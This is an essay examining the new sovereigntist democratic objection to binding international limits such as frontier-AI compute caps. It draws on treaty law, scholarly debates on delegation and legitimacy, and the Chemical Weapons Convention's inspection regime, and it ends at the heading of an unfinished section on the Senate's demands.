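# New Sovereigntism and the Democratic Objection to Binding International Limits on AI

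## What the new sovereigntists argue

New sovereigntism is the view that a democracy may and should refuse international rules that its own constitution and voters do not control. Its main proponents are American lawyers and policy thinkers, who developed it in the 1990s during disputes over human rights treaties, chemical weapons inspections, climate targets and an international criminal court. They want to protect self-rule, which they often call popular sovereignty. A people has self-rule when its own elected institutions can make and change the laws it lives under.

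The Trump administration has since extended the objection to artificial intelligence, where some researchers and officials want binding international limits. Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model takes a vast number of calculations, and the computing power used is called compute. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. A compute cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP used to train any one model. Someone has to set the cap, revise it as training methods improve and check that companies stay below it, and a new sovereigntist will ask whether American voters could ever dismiss whoever does this.

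### Who they are

Peter Spiro, an opponent of the new sovereigntists and then a law professor at Hofstra University, coined their name in *The New Sovereigntists* (2000), an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. He noted that hostility to international bodies was an old American tradition, but he was surprised that professors at well-regarded universities had begun to develop a theory to support it. He did not consider these professors isolationists. They were content for the United States to join agreements that served it, especially trade agreements, but wanted it to be free to decline the rest, an attitude he called "international law a la carte".

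Spiro's examples included Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist at Cornell; John Bolton of the American Enterprise Institute, later ambassador to the United Nations; and the law professors John Yoo, Jack Goldsmith and Curtis Bradley. John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, set out the position in his 2011 book *Sovereignty or Submission*. Patrick's critical review of the book, *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay?*, links the group to the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' network. Supporters dislike the label "new sovereigntists", and *A review of Sovereignty or Submission*, a sympathetic review in the Claremont Review of Books, treats it as a term of derision. In *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000), Bolton instead used the term "Americanists", who he said had slept while "Globalists" advanced in one field after another.

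The position's age depends on what one takes to be its core. On a panel that The UnPopulist published as *What Would the Consequences of the Liberal International Order Collapsing Into Sovereigntist Nation States Be?* (2025), the historian Jennifer Mittelstadt dated the American movement to the fight over the League of Nations in 1919. Opponents of the League feared for the Constitution and, in her account, also feared that peoples they thought uncivilised would gain a say over white Americans. Many of the later groups she has studied opposed wider voting rights at home. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, on the same panel, traced the idea to England in 1688, when Parliament claimed final authority over the king because it represented the nation. Mittelstadt's history is a good reason to doubt the motives of some who have invoked sovereignty, but it does not show that the democratic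 argument is unsound. Fukuyama, a critic of the present American right, defended a modest version of that argument.

### How the United States takes on an international obligation

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them in international law. A state gives its final consent by ratifying it. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty, but only after two thirds of the senators present approve. The president can also make an executive agreement without that vote. Congress can authorise one by ordinary majorities in the House and the Senate, or the president can conclude one alone, using powers the office already has. All three routes can bind the country internationally, but they differ in who at home has to agree.

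New sovereigntists tend to insist on Senate approval for some international agreements but not others. In a 2009 newspaper article, Bolton and Yoo urged Congress to hold the president to a two-thirds Senate vote for agreements on climate, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court. *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption*, published in Reason, replied that the two did not object to Bretton Woods, the postwar monetary settlement, or to the GATT and NAFTA trade agreements, none of which had gone through that vote. *Yoo and Bolton Against Congressional-Executive Agreements (But See Yoo)* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris, argued that historical practice, which changes, was the better guide to which route an agreement on a given subject may take. The Senate route is also not plainly more democratic, because although it requires a larger majority, it gives no vote to the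 House of Representatives, whose seats are allocated by population.

Even after a treaty is ratified, an American court may not enforce it. The Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes supreme law. Courts apply some treaties directly, which lawyers call self-executing, but cannot enforce others until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. In Law & Liberty's *Debating Sovereignty*, Julian Ku and John Yoo argue that courts should presume every treaty needs such a statute, so that any rule with domestic effects passes through both houses like other laws. They recommend this as prudent, without insisting that the Constitution requires it. Bradley and Goldsmith took a similar position on customary international law, which arises from the settled practice of countries rather than from signed agreements. According to Joyner (2001), they held that its rules are not federal law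 unless the elected branches enact them.

Sovereigntists' fears are mostly about delegation, which means giving an international body authority to make, change, apply or enforce rules after a state has joined. A treaty delegates nothing, however strict its limit, if it fixes that limit in its text, requires a fresh ratification for any change and leaves enforcement to each member's own police and courts. It delegates a good deal if a majority of members can tighten the limit later, or if international inspectors can enter factories to check compliance.

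### Vague rules, distant lawmakers and the right to opt out

Spiro divided the sovereigntists' case into three arguments and thought all of them flawed. One is that the content of international law is vague and intrudes too readily on domestic affairs. Goldsmith criticized the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty that protects people against discrimination on any ground, including "status". He asked whether that covered age, weight or beauty. The worry is that a country will agree to a harmless generality and later find that it has become a specific obligation the country would have refused. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books makes the same complaint about the UN convention on disability, which leaves "disability" undefined and calls it an evolving concept. Bolton objected to the intrusion on domestic affairs, arguing that there was a globalist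 proposal for virtually every area of public policy.

Spiro answered that the American Constitution is no clearer. "Due process" and "equal protection" had little specific meaning until the Supreme Court interpreted them, and the states ratified them anyway. This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness alone. But an elected president nominates the justices and an elected Senate confirms them, while the committee that interprets the Covenant answers to no single electorate. The complaint about vague words therefore depends on a complaint about who interprets them. It would have little force against a ceiling stated in FLOP, at least until someone had the power to change the ceiling.

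The attack on the lawmaking process therefore carries more weight. Yoo warned of rulemaking power passing to organisations without American openness and accountability, and he and Ku later described such bodies as "unaccountable to any nation". Rabkin's *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (2005) gives the most detailed examples. The European Union's permanent bureaucracy issues regulations that take direct effect in member states, and its Court of Justice has claimed authority to override national constitutions, all on the basis of treaties. In the 1990s the UN Security Council set up two war crimes tribunals by resolution, with no new treaty for any legislature to approve. The UN's Human Rights Committee suggested that a state could be bound even by provisions it had expressly excluded when ratifying a treaty.

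Spiro conceded that international institutions had accountability deficits, but replied that member states control these bodies closely and that sovereigntists rejected even the possibility of making them answerable. Member states do have this control, but they share it, and within each government the executive usually exercises it. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist on the 2025 panel, conceded part of the critics' case. He noted that President Truman took the Korean War to the Security Council but never asked Congress to declare war, and that presidents in the 1990s often went to the Council first to bypass the legislature. An international body can be quite responsive to the White House and still weaken voters' control through their representatives.

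The last argument is that the United States has both the power and the right to opt out. Rabkin argued that the strongest and richest country in the world could guard its sovereignty because others wanted its markets and would adapt. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2006), Bolton went further and regarded treaties as "political obligations" that do not legally bind those who sign them. Bradley added that the federal government sometimes has no choice, because joining certain human rights treaties without conditions would invade powers the Constitution leaves to the states.

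Spiro replied by predicting that economic pressure would bring the United States into line whatever the Senate did, much as a boycott of French wine had helped push President Chirac to give up nuclear testing. He expected foreign investors to make American states stop the executions that most offended opinion abroad. In 2002 the Supreme Court did bar the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and it mentioned world opinion in a footnote. The change came from judges rather than investors, and Rabkin cites the case as a warning that courts were importing foreign standards without a vote by American legislators. In *Sovereigntism's Twilight* (2013), Spiro admitted that sovereigntists were doing well in the courts but still predicted, as he had for thirteen years, that globalisation would eventually defeat them.

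The dispute over American power has little to do with democracy, whoever is right. Rabkin himself, in *America's sovereignty at stake*, uses Lincoln's definition of sovereignty as "a political community without a political superior" and stresses that it concerns rightful authority, not how many troops a country has. If voters have a right to govern themselves, Danish voters have it as much as American ones, although Denmark is in a much weaker position to refuse international commitments.

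### The democratic objection as an argument

The authors rarely set out their reasoning in steps. A reconstruction that keeps only the democratic part looks like this:

1. A government is legitimate only if the governed consent to it.
2. In a democracy that consent has to be renewable: voters can replace the people who make the law and, through their representatives, can change the law itself.
3. Some international agreements give power to officials, judges or foreign governments whom those voters cannot replace, and produce rules that the voters' representatives cannot change on their own.
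4. Where an agreement does this, the voters lose part of their power to rule themselves.
5. A democracy should not give up that power, even in return for real benefits.
6. So a democracy should refuse such agreements.

In an interview with Lopez (2011), Fonte presented the opening premise as the lesson of the American founding. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Sovereignty or Submission* (2011), he contrasts "Westphalian" sovereignty, which belongs to the state or its ruler, with "Philadelphian" sovereignty, which belongs to the people. Rabkin's idea of "ultimate accountability to the electorate" underlies premise 2. Claremont Review of Books' *The S Word* reports his fear that Americans would lose their connection to their own government if international institutions made policy. Bolton states premise 4 most bluntly. In a later book, which the Center for American Progress quotes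 in order to attack it, he says that ceding sovereignty to institutions that other nations also influence means "reducing our control over government".

Premise 3 applies only to some agreements, and the more careful sovereigntists mean it that way. Rabkin accepts that states may restrict even their freedom to make war, as treaties of alliance and neutrality have done for centuries. He objects to giving an international authority the final say on when a restriction applies and when it has lapsed. He adds that, on the traditional view, the government that makes a treaty can repudiate it, just as Congress can repeal a statute. Fonte also distinguishes "international" cooperation between sovereign states, which he accepts, from "supranational" authority above them. Their argument therefore does not by itself justify refusing all binding limits on AI.

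Most critics of the argument dispute premise 5. Fonte treats self-government as the vital interest that all other interests serve, and calls giving it up democratic suicide. Fukuyama answers that a people exercises its sovereignty when it delegates authority because it judges this to be in its interest. On a weaker reading of the premise, self-rule may be traded only for something very important and only as far as necessary. The conclusion then becomes a presumption rather than a prohibition. This reading seems more defensible, since democracies already place some domestic decisions beyond the easy reach of voters.

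Only democracies can make this objection. China, as Fukuyama points out, insists on its sovereignty more consistently than any other country, but as a one-party state it cannot appeal to premise 2.

New sovereigntists usually pair this argument with two others. The first is that a given treaty violates the US Constitution, as Yoo and Robert Bork argued of chemical weapons inspections. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), Yoo combines this with the democratic objection, arguing that letting people who are not American officers search American sites would violate both popular sovereignty and the Appointments Clause. But either objection can apply without the other. A constitutional amendment could fix the legal defect without making the inspectors any more accountable to voters. A treaty could also breach the division of powers between Washington and the states without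 giving foreigners any authority.

The other argument made alongside the democratic objection is that rivals cheat. Fonte doubts that a stronger China would keep to rules it accepted when it was weak, but he separates this "pragmatic and realist" point from the argument from principle that follows. The democratic objection would still apply if every rival kept every promise. The two arguments can even conflict. The obvious remedy for cheating is a strong inspectorate with access to private sites in every member country, which is the sort of body that Yoo thought offensive to popular sovereignty. Anyone who makes both arguments against a limit on AI should say which matters more.

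### Five questions to put to an agreement

Whether premises 3 and 4 are true of an agreement depends on its terms. A reader can identify the relevant terms by asking five questions, which apply in the same way to a weapons treaty, an environmental protocol or a cap on compute.

1. Which elected body consented? Two thirds of the Senate, majorities in both houses and a president acting alone are different degrees of consent, and a resolution of an international council may involve no legislature at all.
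2. Who can change the rule later? If each change needs a new ratification, voters' representatives keep control of it; if other members or an expert body can change it, the original consent has to stretch over rules that nobody had yet written.
3. Does the rule act directly on citizens and firms? It may bind only the state, which then passes its own law, or it may reach people without that step, through courts that apply it directly or inspectors at the factory gate.
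4. Who can overrule or remove the decision-makers? The answer may be a national legislature or court, the member governments acting together, or nobody.
5. What does leaving cost? A right to withdraw on a few months' notice keeps the final decision at home, but trade penalties, sanctions or the threat of force can make that right worth very little.

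## Whether a people bound by treaties still governs itself

Critics could deny that voters should refuse an agreement even if it does badly on all five questions. Joining may itself have been an act of self-rule, the voters may have gained something that makes up for the self-rule they lost, and people in other countries may have claims of their own.

### Joining a treaty as an act of self-rule

A twenty-five-year mortgage limits a borrower's freedom, but she can buy the house only because she can make a binding promise. In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), the law professor Oona Hathaway defends treaties along similar lines, though she thinks the comparison with a contract is too simple. An international body can issue decisions that bind a state only because the state granted it that authority, and in most cases the state can take the authority back. This is her reply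 to the objection that such decisions seem to violate a state's independence, since outsiders cannot place an independent state under a duty. When a state delegates authority, the delegation is "another site through which that authority is expressed". Some conservatives also put great weight on consent, and a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls it the key to international law.

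The first problem with the mortgage comparison is who consents. A woman who signs a mortgage pays it herself, but the officials who accept a treaty may not be the ones who normally make the law, as when the Senate acts without the House or the president acts alone. The United States is unusual in this, since Hathaway reports that the great majority of countries ratify treaties by a procedure equivalent to the one they use for legislation. Where the two procedures differ, officials can use a treaty to get a policy that the legislature would refuse. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments on condition that they change their policies, and research Hathaway cites found that governments were more likely to seek an IMF agreement when more people at home had the power to block legislation.

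This is a serious complaint, but it is about domestic procedure. Hathaway's remedy is to send more American agreements through both houses of Congress, which would require no action from other countries.

The stronger rejoinder is that a treaty lets today's majority bind tomorrow's. In early modern Europe a treaty often bound only the princes who signed it. Treaty obligations now survive changes of government and even revolutions. Hathaway counts 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among 187 states, so many populations live under treaties that a very different regime accepted for them. Even in a stable democracy, a party that has lost an election can keep some control over policy through the treaties it made in office. The democratic objection requires consent to be renewable, and by that standard a vote taken thirty years ago is not enough.

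But domestic law also binds the future. A government that sells thirty-year bonds commits taxpayers who are too young to vote. A constitution does this on a larger scale. Americans live under rules ratified by people long dead, and changing them requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. According to Hathaway, most constitutional theorists who have considered the puzzle answer that such limits help a people achieve what it wants over the long run. They compare such a people to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anyone who accepts this argument for constitutions cannot object to treaties merely because they bind the future.

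A sovereigntist can reply that Americans wrote their own constitution and can amend it without asking anyone else. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld contrasts the Constitution, which he regards as the product of popular deliberation and consent, with international organisations run by diplomats and technical experts. The difference is real, since a country normally needs other countries to agree before it can change the terms of a treaty.

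But a treaty is often easier to leave than a constitution is to amend. A people can usually amend its constitution without other countries' consent, though with great difficulty. It can rarely change a treaty alone, but most treaties contain a withdrawal clause. Congress can also pass a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, and American courts will then apply the statute. The United States remains in breach of international law and may face retaliation, but its own legislature has decided its domestic law.

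Hathaway's defence therefore depends on the right to leave, and she accepts that some treaties do not provide one. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and most lawyers regard it as irrevocable. Under the Vienna Convention, which sets the general rules for treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw on its own from an agreement that does not mention withdrawal. A legal right to leave may also mean little in practice. Hathaway infers that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have lost no meaningful sovereignty because they can withdraw. But she also asks whether membership is truly voluntary for a small country when it brings access to the markets of 150 others.

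A treaty may also come to bind a state in ways it did not agree to. The European Court of Justice ruled that European law overrides national law, and that individuals can rely on it directly in national courts. The founding treaty provided for neither, and several member governments opposed both. Hathaway thinks that such unintended consequences may be the most important source of conflict between delegation and sovereignty. Defenders of the court can say that the governments knew they were creating a body whose rulings would develop the law. That seems right for the kinds of rulings the governments could have foreseen, but it is much less convincing when a court enlarges its own powers beyond what they agreed to.

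Unequal power also casts doubt on consent, though mostly for countries other than the United States. In the 2000s Washington pressed more than a hundred governments to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court, and some that refused risked losing military or economic aid. Hathaway distinguishes such threats from mere competitive pressure. One political scientist argued that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because it feared the effects of staying outside a deal between Canada and the United States. Hathaway says that even if this is true, nobody coerced Mexico, because it had no right to stop the other two from trading on better terms.

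### Whether international bodies can improve a democracy

The defence from consent treats an international body as a burden that voters have chosen to accept. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), the political scientists Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik go further, arguing that such a body can make a country more democratic. By democracy they mean a whole people ruling itself over time and after careful thought, rather than doing whatever a majority wants today. Elections are essential to this, but every modern democracy also gives some decisions to courts, central banks and expert agencies that voters cannot dismiss. If those institutions can serve self-rule at home, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik see no reason why similar ones abroad could not.

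Keohane and his co-authors take trade as their first example. A tariff might cost each of 100 million households $10 a year and bring each of a thousand firms $900,000. Households would lose $1 billion in total and the firms would gain $900 million, so the tariff would do net harm. But no household would spend much time fighting over $10, while every firm would hire a lobbyist. Keohane and his co-authors think American tariffs rose in roughly this way until 1930, when Congress raised them to a record level.

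Trade agreements give exporters a reason to lobby against protection at home, because each country lowers its barriers only if the others do. The president negotiates the whole package and represents a wider public than any single member of Congress. An international panel then rules on complaints, which gives opponents of a tariff a public standard to appeal to. Governments have used these panels heavily, filing 269 complaints in the WTO's first eight years, compared with 535 in the forty-six years of the previous system.

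A majority can outvote an unpopular minority every time, and national judges may be slow to help, but an international court does not depend on that majority. The European Court of Human Rights issued more than 8,000 judgments between 1960 and the late 2000s, and the complainant won about 80 per cent of them. The winners included gay people whom the British military had discriminated against.

International bodies can also improve public debate by collecting evidence that no single government would gather and by making governments defend their plans to sceptical foreigners. Keohane and colleagues cite the UN's panel on climate science as an example. Before the Iraq war, several democracies on the Security Council refused to support an invasion, which Keohane and colleagues regard as a useful warning that the American government and media ignored.

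Keohane and colleagues do not say that international bodies always help. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people whom a UN committee, meeting in private, had linked to terrorism. About 450 people and organisations in Europe lost access to their property without the safeguards that an accused person would normally have. Trade panels do not always favour the general public either. In 1991 one ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing, but protests ensured that the ruling never took effect. Keohane and colleagues treat this as a sign that well-functioning democracies can correct such mistakes. But domestic politics had to protect voters from an institution that was supposed to make domestic politics work better.

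In their dissent, *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) argue that representation is what makes a government democratic, while protection of minorities and sound debate are benefits that other kinds of government can also provide. Even if democracy and international bodies each make a society better, it does not follow that international bodies make it more democratic.

They also doubt that an international body can resist the interests that have captured a legislature. The more power it has to override powerful groups at home, the more those groups have to gain by taking it over. In the research they cite, contributions from financial firms strongly influenced how American legislators voted on an IMF bailout, and private lenders helped to shape the conditions that the IMF attached to its loans. Other studies examine how governments used foreign aid to buy votes at the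 UN and the International Whaling Commission. Voters can remove a corrupt legislator, but international officials answer either to member governments, which the body is meant to correct, or to nobody.

Gartzke and Naoi add that the trade example does not fit the theory. The American tariff reform of 1934 was an act of Congress that let the president make deals with one country at a time. It was meant to help exporters, and consumers benefited as a by-product.

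In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) reply that Gartzke and Naoi misquoted them. The original passage called popular participation only one democratic value among several, and Gartzke and Naoi replaced participation with "representation". The difference matters because a minority that loses every vote has taken part without getting much representation. A court that protects it may make the system more representative while giving voters less to decide. But Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik agree that international bodies create winners and losers and so attract pressure from special interests. They call this Gartzke and Naoi's most important point, and leave to future research the question of when such bodies are easier to capture than national governments.

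A sovereigntist does not need to win that empirical argument, because voters may reasonably prefer their own mistakes to somebody else's good decisions. Keohane and colleagues partly agree, saying that an elite body which kept overriding an informed and fairly represented public would be "benign technocracy, perhaps, but not democracy". They think American membership of the WTO passes this test, because Congress approved it in 1994 after extensive debate and Robert Dole, whom they describe as an opponent of membership, then lost the 1996 presidential election. The vote in Congress is good evidence, but the election is poor evidence because people had many other reasons to vote against Dole.

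They are right, at least, that giving up direct control over a decision does not always make a country less democratic. But they also expect the benefits to be greatest in international bodies where well-functioning democracies predominate. A worldwide limit on frontier AI would have to include China, so its supporters could not simply assume the same benefits.

### Whether self-rule within borders still makes sense

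Both sides of that exchange assume that a people can govern itself within its own borders, and disagree about what helps it do so. Goodhart and Taninchev question that assumption in *The new sovereigntist challenge for global governance* (2011). They grant that the new sovereigntists have identified "a real and serious tension" between global governance and popular sovereignty, but argue that the legitimacy of democracy conceived as popular sovereignty depends on factual conditions that no longer hold. People in a country that bans a pollutant and regulates its banks can still breathe what neighbouring countries release and suffer from a crash that began elsewhere. If a country's laws no longer control what happens to its people, it is unclear what their vote on those laws is worth. Goodhart and Taninchev conclude that democrats need an idea of democracy that doesn't rely on sovereignty at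 the global level but still respects democracy within states.

Sovereignty in Rabkin's sense is about who has rightful authority, and a people can keep that authority even as its power over events declines. If its laws control less, it may have more reason to hold on to the control it still has. It is also unclear what would replace popular sovereignty. In an essay on the European Union, Goodhart warned that detaching democracy from the state is "much less straightforward than critics often imagine", because the moral and factual assumptions of democratic theory depend on each other.

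Interdependence, however, weakens the claim that a binding treaty only takes power away from voters. As Keohane and colleagues observe, states that sign one give up some discretion at home and gain influence over foreign policies that affect them. For example, a country might accept a limit on its own emissions in exchange for the same limit on its neighbour's. Whether its voters benefit overall depends on how much the neighbour's emissions matter to them and whether the neighbour complies.

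In *The new sovereigntism and transnational law* (2016), the philosopher Seyla Benhabib seeks to keep popular sovereignty but separate it from state sovereignty. State sovereignty is a government's supreme authority over its territory, while popular sovereignty is the people's power to make their own laws. A treaty that stops a government from silencing its critics reduces state sovereignty but increases popular sovereignty, because citizens who can speak and organise have more say over the law. Benhabib also argues that international human rights are so abstract that each country needs to interpret them. Legislatures, courts and social movements argue over what a right requires and adapt it to local conditions, a process she calls "democratic iterations".

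Her main case is *Hirst v the United Kingdom*. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the right to free elections. To a sovereigntist this looks like foreign judges overruling a parliament, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. But the members who voted had been elected by an electorate that excluded the prisoners. Balkin and Levinson note in *The Problem of "Popular" "Sovereignty"* (2025) that the idea of popular sovereignty has long had ambiguities, and *Hirst* raises an old one about who belongs to the people. A majority vote cannot easily settle that question, because one must first decide who may vote.

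That does not mean foreign judges should settle the question either. Britain eventually made a small change, allowing some prisoners on temporary release to vote, and the other European governments accepted it. This can be described as a democratic iteration or as a government waiting for a court to give up. A deeper objection is that protecting individuals is different from giving a people the power to act together. In *Unpopular Sovereignty?*, Somek and Wilkinson recall that constitutional thinkers originally presented popular sovereignty as a form of collective action. A person might have excellent rights under a constitution that she and her fellow citizens could not change.

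Benhabib's argument is also narrower than it may seem. Of five common democratic objections to international law, she concentrates on two, the loss of exclusive democratic control and the loss of self-determination. She does not dwell on the complaint that treaties strengthen presidents and prime ministers against legislatures. Her argument works best for treaties that protect the rights of people whom a democracy has excluded. A limit on an industry, even a good one, does not usually give a voice in politics to anyone who lacked one.

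### How democratic an international body has to be

Sovereigntists judge international bodies to be less democratic than an elected legislature. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who did not share their nationalism, made a similar comparison in 1999 and doubted that international organisations could be democratic. In Keohane and colleagues' summary, he saw these organisations as bureaucratic, separate from democratic institutions at home and giving ordinary citizens no real part in their decisions. Dahl noted that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in a well-run democracy, and he saw no reason to expect them to have more control over a more distant body. He did not tell countries to stay out, since an international organisation may achieve important goals, but he wanted governments to weigh the loss of democracy against those goals.

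Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). By legitimacy they mean the right to rule: an institution has it if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if those it addresses have reason to comply even with rules they dislike. They thought it a mistake to require full democracy, which no global institution could achieve at present. They also thought the consent of states too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. Their own standard has several parts:

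- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in serious injustice, which at a minimum means that it respects the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide as well.
- Its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge whether it meets the other conditions, and enough opportunity to challenge its aims and the way it answers for its conduct.

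The last condition provides much of the accountability that elections provide at home. Journalists, legislators and private organisations can expose a failure and press member governments to reform the institution or withdraw support, though they cannot vote the officials out.

This will seem to a sovereigntist to change the subject. An institution could satisfy every condition even if voters in a given country could not dismiss the institution's officials or reverse its rules. It could also keep the consent of democratic states in general after one of them had turned against it. Unless that country could withdraw, its people would then live under rules they no longer accept. Somebody also has to judge whether the institution's benefits exceed those of the alternatives, and governments that have invested years in it are unlikely to be neutral.

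The two standards are compatible because Dahl asks whether the people subject to a decision control it, while Buchanan and Keohane ask whether governments and citizens have good reason to support an institution they do not fully control. A government can agree with Dahl that a body is undemocratic and still have good reason to join, but it should not then tell its voters that they have lost nothing.

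It seems sensible to demand more democracy from a body with more discretion. A laboratory that measures emissions against a fixed limit needs to be competent and honest, but hardly anyone would insist on electing its chemists. A council that can lower the limit is making law, so voters have a much stronger claim to be able to remove its members, or at least to reject its decisions.

### Harm to people who have no vote

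The discussion so far has considered only the voters of a country that accepts a limit, but a limit may also protect people in other countries. Self-rule gives a people authority over its own affairs, and some of its decisions also concern those outside its borders.

Suppose the voters of country A are considering a large industrial project near their border with country B. The project would earn A $6 billion, but it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that would do $300 billion of damage in A and $900 billion in B. A's expected loss is $3 billion, so on average the project leaves A $3 billion better off, and its voters approve it in a fair referendum. B's expected loss is $9 billion, so the two countries together have an expected net loss of $6 billion.

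The referendum was democratic, but three quarters of the expected damage falls on people who had no vote in it. A can fairly say that it does not make laws for the people of B, but this does not show that it may put them at risk without their consent. A man's right to run his own household does not entitle him to store explosives against his neighbour's wall. Hathaway makes a related point that a state's sovereignty depends on recognition by other states, and so can reasonably carry a duty to respect their sovereign rights. B's voters may also have banned such projects at home to avoid this kind of accident. If so, A's decision defeats the purpose of B's law, and B can appeal to self-rule as well.

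So the people of B might be entitled to information, safety measures or compensation. If A had to pay B in advance for the expected damage, the project would cost A $12 billion in total and earn it $6 billion, and A's voters would presumably drop it. Keohane and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, that a democracy should open its public debate to the outsiders its decisions affect. The people of B could then take part in A's debate, but they still couldn't vote on the project.

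The claim does not amount to a veto. Suppose a safer design cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss falls to $0.3 billion in A and $0.9 billion in B, and the project is now worth $4.8 billion to the two countries together. If B had a veto, it could still block the project, or demand nearly all of A's $5.7 billion gain in return for accepting an expected loss of $0.9 billion.

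B's claim also doesn't show that an international council should decide. A third country, C, might sell the same product as the project but be too far away to suffer damage from an accident. If the three countries decided by majority vote, C could join B in banning even the safer design to protect its own industry. Gartzke and Naoi expect this kind of capture. Governments have found narrower solutions. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to a tribunal, which awarded damages and set limits on that one smelter.

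An accident that could kill people everywhere would be harder to deal with, because no country would be as safe as C and there might be nobody left to compensate. That is a strong case for a rule that many countries accept before the project starts, and A's voters could not dismiss it by calling the project their own business. They could still ask who will interpret the rule, who will inspect the site and how they can get the rule changed if it proves mistaken. Countries with no part in making the rule could ask the same questions. If a council imposed it on them anyway, as one draft AI treaty would have it do, they would have much the same complaint against the council as B has against A.

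## International inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention

In April 1997 the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets officials of an international organisation enter privately owned American factories. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they already have. Negotiations began under President Reagan, the United States signed under the first President Bush, and President Clinton and the Senate had to decide whether to ratify it.

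Nobody can verify a ban on chemical weapons without inspecting civilian plants. As Yoo pointed out, making mustard gas takes only a vat and two common industrial chemicals, and a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could produce a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year. The inspections therefore cover much of the chemical industry, and this reach gave the new sovereigntists one of their best examples of an international body with power over private citizens.

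### How the inspections work

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the convention set up in The Hague. Each member reports every year on plants that make or use relevant chemicals, and inspectors make routine visits to check the reports. How closely they inspect a plant depends on its chemicals. Schedule 1 lists substances such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with more commercial uses. A fourth group covers plants that make many ordinary organic chemicals. In 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected more than 10,000 American sites to fall into this group, compared with perhaps a few dozen in Schedule 1. Inspectors may interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of outside laboratories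 that analyse the samples and must keep passing proficiency tests.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, whether or not the place is connected to chemicals. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours, three quarters of its members find the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host government can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation, and may take account of its own constitutional rules on searches and property, but not to hide a violation.

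The full membership elects 41 governments to the Council for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe has five, Latin America and the Caribbean have seven, and a group of Western and other states, including the United States, has ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Some seats in each region go to the countries with the largest chemical industries, which favours the United States, but no country has a permanent seat or a veto. Russia lost its seat in the 2023 election. Most decisions on important matters need two thirds of the Council, or 28 votes, but blocking a challenge inspection takes 31.

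### The objections of Yoo and Bork

Yoo based his objection on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. It requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, though Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. Yoo argued that inspectors appear to meet that description because they choose which American sites to search and federal law compels the owners to let them in. Yet no American official appoints them, gives them orders or can dismiss them.

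Yoo reads the clause as a protection for voters, who can press the president and Congress to replace federal officers who enforce the law badly. The Supreme Court has held that the president and Congress cannot waive this protection, so the Senate could not fix the problem merely by consenting to the treaty. Yoo recognised that the inspectors' independence had a purpose, since a government that means to cheat cannot be trusted to inspect itself. That independence makes inspectors credible to other countries, but it also puts them beyond the control of American voters.

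Robert Bork, a former federal judge, objected to the searches on constitutional grounds. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a free-market group, quotes his argument at length in its *Citizens' Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997), addressed to senators. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant. Bork warns that a foreign state could have an American site searched without the grounds a warrant requires, and that employees would have to answer questions and hand over documents. He adds that taking samples and data might amount to seizing property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that inspectors who stole trade secrets would go unpunished.

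Courts allow some searches without a warrant in heavily regulated industries, but Bork argued that most of the 3,000 to 8,000 companies he expected the treaty to cover were not in such industries. Roger Pilon went further in testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and called the exception itself pernicious. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that the inspections would respect the Fourth Amendment.

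A warrant requirement would largely meet Bork's objection but not Yoo's, since a warrant does not change who carries out the search.

### What the Senate demanded

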